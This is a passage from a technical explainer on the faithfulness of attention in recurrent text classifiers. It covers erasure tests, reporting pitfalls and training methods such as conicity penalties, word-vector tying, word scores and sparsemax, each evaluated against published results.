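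Gradient rankings account for whether a state supports or opposes the predicted class. To test how much of their advantage in recurrent models comes from this, an experimenter could also rank states by the absolute value of the product, which removes that information. If this ranking needs about as many erasures as attention does, attention's main fault is that it doesn't account for direction. That fault would still matter to anyone who reads the highlighted words as reasons for the prediction.

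In tasks such as translation, where flips come too easily, Serrano and Smith say that their test would need a meaningful threshold for change. One option is to measure how far the whole output distribution moves. Huang and Chan use the Hellinger distance between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_y \left(\sqrt{p_y} - \sqrt{q_y}\right)^2}$$

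It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outputs. For longer generated text, they calculate their scores at every fifth token and average them. This avoids trivial flips, but a switch to a synonym can still count as a large change. One can also choose the rival in advance, such as a word that would make the translation wrong, and track the lead over that word alone.

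### Selection and noise

How a study counts texts whose prediction never flips can decide the result. Crothers and colleagues gave such texts a fraction removed of 1. On the toxic comments, the average was then 0.70 for BERT and 0.88 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa looked worse. If they had excluded those texts, as Serrano and Smith did, the averages would have been about 0.67 and 0.16, and RoBERTa would have looked far better. But those averages would have covered only 14% of RoBERTa's texts, compared with 91% of BERT's. Neither rule is wrong, but a report should give the share of texts whose prediction never flipped, separately for each predicted class.

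A single random order is a poor baseline for a single text. In example A above, the number of erasures across random orders averages 3.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Over 1,000 such texts, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.05, but for claims about particular texts the experimenter should average many orders per text.

The baseline must be the average result across the random orders, not the best one. Picking the best is a form of random search, which can perform well. Hase and colleagues gave random search and LIME the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model. In nine of ten comparisons, random search was better than LIME at finding a small set of tokens that preserved the model's confidence.

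Results can also vary between training runs, and a large test set does not reduce this variation. Testing one model on 650,000 Amazon reviews gives a precise result for that model, but training it again might produce a model with a different result. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained BiLSTMs and convolutional networks with attention ten times each, changing only the random seed. The BiLSTMs' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Yet on average, 40% to 60% of the most important items differed between runs.

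That figure may sound worse than it is. The paper compares the top 20% of words by Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct words across two sets that appear in only one of them. Two sets of 20 words that share 15 are 40% apart by this measure. Gradients and LIME also varied between runs.

Each run's ranking may be faithful to its own model, but a claim about BiLSTMs in general needs several runs, with the uncertainty calculated across them. The models may also differ in accuracy. Madsen and colleagues trained five BiLSTMs on the bAbI task with two supporting sentences and got an average accuracy of 68%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 77%. An erasure result from one of those runs could depend mostly on how well that model learned the task.

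Text length affects what the fraction removed means. A fraction of 0.1 is two states in a 20-word sentence and 40 in a 400-word review, and a reader can take in two states but not 40. Long texts may also contain many states that the model hardly uses. Edin and colleagues think this is why their correction made less difference on long texts, where most removals have no effect and pull all the scores closer together. It helps to report the number of erasures as well as the fraction, and to group texts of similar length.

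### Checklist for a published erasure result

1. Did the researchers erase hidden states and rescale the rest, or did they delete or mask words?
2. Do they compare attention on the same model with random orders and, if the output layer is linear, with the smallest flipping set?
3. If they compare models, do they allow for how easily each one flips?
4. How much attention was left at the flip, and did the context vector still resemble those from training?
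5. How many texts never flipped or flipped only at the vector of zeros, which classes did the model predict for them, and did they count in the averages?
6. Do they report changes in the lead as well as flips?
7. How many training runs and random orders did they use, and does the stated uncertainty cover the runs?
8. Do they give the number of erasures as well as the fraction, and how many states did they erase between checks?
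9. Did they choose any training setting because it lowered the fraction removed?

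## Training a recurrent model so that attention ranks states better

Researchers have tried to improve the attention ranking by making hidden states less alike, tying each state to its word, giving each word a learned score, and setting most attention weights to zero. Where they measured the effect on accuracy, the loss was usually no more than two points. Only the first approach has been tested by erasing states in ranked order, and the evidence for the others is less direct.

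### Making the states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues blamed the poor ranking in ordinary LSTMs on the high conicity of the states, and they devised two ways to lower it. The first changes the LSTM itself. At each position, the network computes a candidate state $\hat h_t$ in the usual way and then subtracts the part that lies along the sum of the earlier states:

$$\hat h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t), \qquad S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t \cdot S_t}{S_t \cdot S_t}\,S_t$$

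The sum points the same way as the mean, so each new state is at right angles to the mean of the earlier ones. If the earlier states sum to (2, 0) and the candidate is (3, 1), the new state is (0, 1). The subtraction doesn't change the memory $m_t$, so information about earlier words can still reach later positions.

The second method keeps the ordinary LSTM and adds a penalty to the training loss:

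$$-\log p(y) + \lambda \cdot \text{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_n)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\lambda$ is 0.1 for SNLI, 0.2 for CNN and 0.5 for the other tasks. (The formula in the paper omits the logarithm, but the surrounding text refers to the log-likelihood, and Mohankumar and colleagues describe the loss as cross-entropy in their slides.)

The penalty lowered conicity by between 70.6% (from 0.68 to 0.20 on SST) and 93.2% (from 0.59 to 0.04 on the Quora questions). The orthogonal LSTM's conicity was between 0.07 and 0.33.

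A short calculation shows why this should make the weights matter more. Suppose all the states in a text have the same length $L$. Their mean $\bar h$ then has length $L$ times the conicity. If the output layer has no constants, the average state margin is

$$\bar s = (w_{\hat y} - w_r) \cdot \bar h \;\le\; \lVert w_{\hat y} - w_r \rVert \, L \cdot \text{conicity}$$

Without the last factor, the right-hand side is the largest margin that any single state could have. The average margin can reach 59% of that maximum at a conicity of 0.59, but only 4% at 0.04. At the lower conicity, the states can't all strongly support the same class, as they could in example B, so the model has to put its attention on the states with large margins to make a confident prediction.

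How far the orthogonal LSTM can lower conicity depends on the length of the text. Each state is at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the total is the sum of the squared lengths. With $n$ states of equal length, conicity is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, about the same as for random directions. On SNLI, measured conicity was 0.27 for both. The penalty can lower conicity further. On the Quora questions, conicity fell to 0.04, far below the random value of 0.30, so many of those states must point in partly opposite directions.

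Even so, low conicity doesn't guarantee that attention matters, since a network could keep all its margins small and equal and compensate by enlarging the output layer's parameters.

### What the diverse states cost

The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 14 tasks. On the other six, neither method lowered accuracy by more than about 2.5 points.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Conicity penalty | Orthogonal states | No recurrence |
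|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes records | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 80.60 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

The penalty is the safer choice. Its only large drop in accuracy was 4.9 points, on CNN. Orthogonal states lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on CNN and 5.3 on the diabetes records. They raised it by 16 points on the two-sentence bAbI task, but that gain is uncertain because Mohankumar and colleagues give only one figure per model, and Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy on this task varies widely between training runs.

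The last column shows that on SST, both modified LSTMs did no better than a network that processes each word separately, and on IMDB they kept only a fraction of the LSTM's small advantage over that network. Someone who wants readable attention on tasks like these could drop the recurrence. The method is more useful on Amazon, CNN and the tweets, where the penalized LSTM kept most of the LSTM's advantage.

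### How the diverse states did in the tests

When Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention weight, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures in both modified models than in the ordinary LSTM. They conclude that the top-ranked states in the modified models concisely describe the decision.

That doesn't show how much the ranking itself improved, because more fragile decisions flip sooner under any ranking. The gap between attention order and random order would be better evidence, but Mohankumar and colleagues plot both orders and don't discuss the gap.

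Shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably in both modified models, as the limit on the average margin would suggest. However, this doesn't test whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly.

Agreement between attention and gradients for the input words rose by an average of 65% with the penalty. Much of that average comes from two tasks, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.70 on the two-sentence bAbI task and from 0.19 to 0.58 on the Quora questions. The median rise across the 14 tasks was about 31%. On SNLI, agreement fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 with integrated gradients, even though conicity dropped from 0.56 to 0.12.

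Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a second network to pick out a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. They then measured the share of attention those words received. On IMDB, it rose from 47% to 76%, while the selection shrank from 22% of the text to 17%. The improvement on Amazon is doubtful. Attention to the selected words rose from 35% to 40%, but the selection grew from 16% of the text to 24%, so attention per selected word fell.

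Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the ordinary and penalized models on four tasks, and the majority preferred the penalized model's heatmaps for 62% (SNLI) to 99% (the simplest bAbI task) of the texts. The penalty also reduced the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews from 28.6% to 3.1%. These results suggest that the penalized model's attention is more plausible, but they don't test whether it is faithful to how the model makes its predictions.

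### Tying each state to its word

Low conicity doesn't ensure that the hidden state at "dull" represents the word "dull". Tutek and Šnajder tried to solve this problem in BiLSTMs. Their simplest method was to append the word vector to each hidden state. On IMDB, this had almost no effect on how much the prediction depended on the attention weights, perhaps because the classifier could ignore the word vector and use the rest of the state.

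Their tying method instead adds a penalty for any distance between a state and its word vector $x_t$:

$$\frac{\delta}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. States and word vectors must have the same number of entries, so each direction of the BiLSTM outputs 150 numbers, which together match the 300 entries of a word vector. A state can still take in context, but the penalty grows as the state moves away from its word's vector, and for a neutral word moving away brings little benefit.

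The other method adds a second task, masked-word prediction. The program selects 15% of the words and hides them, replaces them with random words, or leaves them unchanged. It then runs the altered text through the same BiLSTM and predicts each selected word from the state at that position. The prediction layer compares the state with the fixed word vectors, so the state must resemble its word's vector for the prediction to be correct. This encourages the state to identify its own word, though the network has to use the neighboring words to do it.

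The table shows the F1 scores of additive-attention models with trained weights, and how many points the scores fell when Tutek and Šnajder replaced those weights with equal ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 | Lost | Tied: F1 | Lost | Masked words: F1 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 | 95.0 | 3.3 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 9.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 91.5 | 76.3 |
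| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 87.5 | 22.8 |
| Anemia records | 92.4 | 21.6 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 89.7 | 35.0 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points in these experiments and made every model more sensitive to its attention weights. Masked-word prediction was less consistent. It lowered F1 by 2.7 points on the anemia records, and it made the IMDB model with dot-product attention slightly less sensitive, with a loss of 15.3 points instead of 18.6.

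The other measurements suggest that tying worked as intended. On IMDB, the estimated mutual information between word vectors and states rose from 2.46 to 5.19. On AG News, the average probability of the correct class, predicted from a single state, fell from 0.887 to 0.615, close to the neutral value of 0.5. Most states no longer indicated the correct class, so the model's prediction depended on the few that did.

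Equal weights do ruin these models, but the number of F1 points lost is a poor measure of how much attention has improved. With equal weights, the tied IMDB model's F1 was about 31, well below what it would get by calling every review positive. The tied anemia model with dot-product attention fell to an F1 of zero, so it identified no positive cases correctly. These scores are probably so low because averaging hundreds of nearly neutral states leaves every text close to the decision boundary, where a small bias can push almost all of them into one class.

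### Sensitive weights can still be in the wrong order

Tutek and Šnajder argue that attention is more interpretable when predictions are fragile, because fewer alternative sets of weights can produce the same decision. This is a fair answer to Jain and Wallace's objection that very different weights gave the same output. But Tutek and Šnajder did not erase states in ranked order, and a model's output can depend heavily on its attention weights even when those weights rank the decisive state too low.

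| State | Attention weight | State margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 |

The lead is 0.65. Equal attention weights would change it to −0.5 and reverse the decision, so this model would pass a sensitivity test. Yet erasing state 1, which has the most attention, leaves the decision unchanged, while erasing state 2 alone reverses it.

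Tying also seems to help less in deeper networks. On IMDB, replacing the attention weights with equal ones lowered the score by 56.2 points with one LSTM layer, 51.2 with two and 7.6 with three. With masked-word training, the effect of depth followed no clear pattern. On AG News, shuffling the weights lowered the score by 6.6 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 62.5 with three. Tutek and Šnajder reused the settings from their one-layer models for these runs and advise caution about the results. They also say that their methods are "by no means" foolproof, and that one bad explanation could do harm where people base decisions on it.

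### Scaling each state by a word score

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* takes another route to the same goal. The model learns a score $\beta_i$ for each word in its vocabulary and multiplies the hidden state by it:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \beta_i \, h_i$$

The score for "dull" is the same in every text, so it can't depend on the surrounding words. In the simplest version, the score is a learned number times the sum of the word vector's entries. More complex versions learn a separate number for each entry or add a small convolutional network, but they did not do consistently better. For LSTMs, the simplest version changed F1 by between −2 and +4 points across five datasets and two kinds of attention.

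Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method by deleting words rather than erasing hidden states. These are the average fractions of words they had to delete to flip an LSTM's prediction.

| Ranking | Without word scores | With word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The attention ranking improved much less than the other two because it leaves out the new score. With two classes and no constants, the predicted class's lead is now

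$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \beta_i \, (w_{\hat y} - w_r) \cdot h_i$$

The derivative of $z$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $\beta_i (w_{\hat y} - w_r) \cdot h_i$, so the gradient includes the word score. The product ranking therefore includes everything that determines the state's contribution, while the attention weight includes neither the score nor the margin. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.01, while "awful" has a weight of 0.1 and a score of 2. If their margins are equal, "awful" contributes 40 times as much as the comma, but a heatmap of the attention weights would shade the comma darker.

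The scores may even make the weights less informative, because the model can use the score instead of the weight to suppress an unhelpful word. Deleting the word with the most attention flipped 6.2% of LSTM predictions without the scores and 4.8% with them. Deleting the top word in the product ranking flipped 8.3% without the scores and 12.8% with them. When using this method, it is therefore better to show the product ranking, or at least the weights multiplied by the scores.

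Some of the improvement is unrelated to attention. With integrated gradients, which don't use the attention weights as scores, flipping a prediction required deleting an average of 33% of the words in the original LSTMs and 19% in the new ones. The new models' predictions are evidently easier to flip. But the product ranking improved more, going from 11 points behind integrated gradients to about one point behind. The word scores seem to have improved the attention-based ranking relative to a strong alternative, as well as making predictions easier to flip.

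### Setting most weights to zero

A softmax gives every state some attention. Sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016, can give a state none at all. It subtracts a threshold $\theta$ from the attention scores and cuts off anything below zero:

$$\alpha_i = \max(e_i - \theta,\, 0)$$

The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. For "not a dull moment", with scores of 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, the threshold is 1.0. The state at "dull" gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.61, and the other three get zero.

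Sparse attention looks easier to interpret because it highlights only a few words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is, using BiLSTMs, in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* They removed each hidden state, and separately each word, and calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and the resulting changes in the output.

| Dataset | States, softmax | States, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
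|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| SST | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Even with a softmax, attention agreed much better with the importance of states than with the importance of words. This supports distinguishing the weak claim that attention ranks states correctly from the stronger claim that it ranks words correctly. However, some of the agreement on states is automatic, because removing a state with a tiny weight barely changes the context vector.

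With sparsemax, nearly all of the agreement could be automatic. Removing a state with no attention has no effect, so attention and importance both rank it last. Suppose five of the 179 states in an average IMDB review have nonzero weights. Of the pairs that are not tied, 870 compare one of those five with a state that has no attention, and attention necessarily ranks these correctly. Only ten pairs compare the five with each other. If attention ranked those five in reverse order, τ would still be 860/880, or about 0.98. The high figures therefore show that sparse attention identifies a small group of states that could matter, but are very little evidence that it ranks the states within that group correctly.

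Sparsemax did not consistently make attention rank words better. Agreement between attention and gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST but fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB. When Meister and colleagues used a related function with adjustable sparsity on IMDB, agreement with word importance tended to fall as the weights became sparser. They suspect that a model restricted to a few states spreads information differently among its states. This is plausible, since a BiLSTM that can use only three states would probably predict better if those states held evidence from the whole review.

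Their direct evidence for such a shift is weaker. They measured how evenly the words of a text influence each BiLSTM state, on a scale where 1 means equal influence. Sparsemax changed this from 0.71 to 0.72 on IMDB, from 0.75 to 0.68 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.93 to 0.91 on SST. They also write that importance spreads over more words as sparsity increases, but the correlations they report for this are negative (−0.94 on IMDB), which would mean the opposite by their own definitions. They don't compare the accuracy of softmax and sparsemax models, so the effect of sparsity on accuracy is unclear.

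The erasure test should also change when attention weights are sparse. If only five states have nonzero weight, erasing states in attention order empties the context vector after five erasures, so the fraction of states removed is small whether or not the order is right. A random order would mostly erase states with zero weight, which would make attention look far better than chance. A fair test would compare attention's order with random orders of those five states.

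### Stability as a separate goal

Later work has also tried to make attention more stable. *SEAT* (2022), short for "Stable and Explainable Attention", includes BiLSTMs in its experiments and compares its method with ordinary attention and several adversarially trained versions. Stability would help with heatmaps that change between training runs or after small disturbances, but stable weights can still rank the decisive state second.
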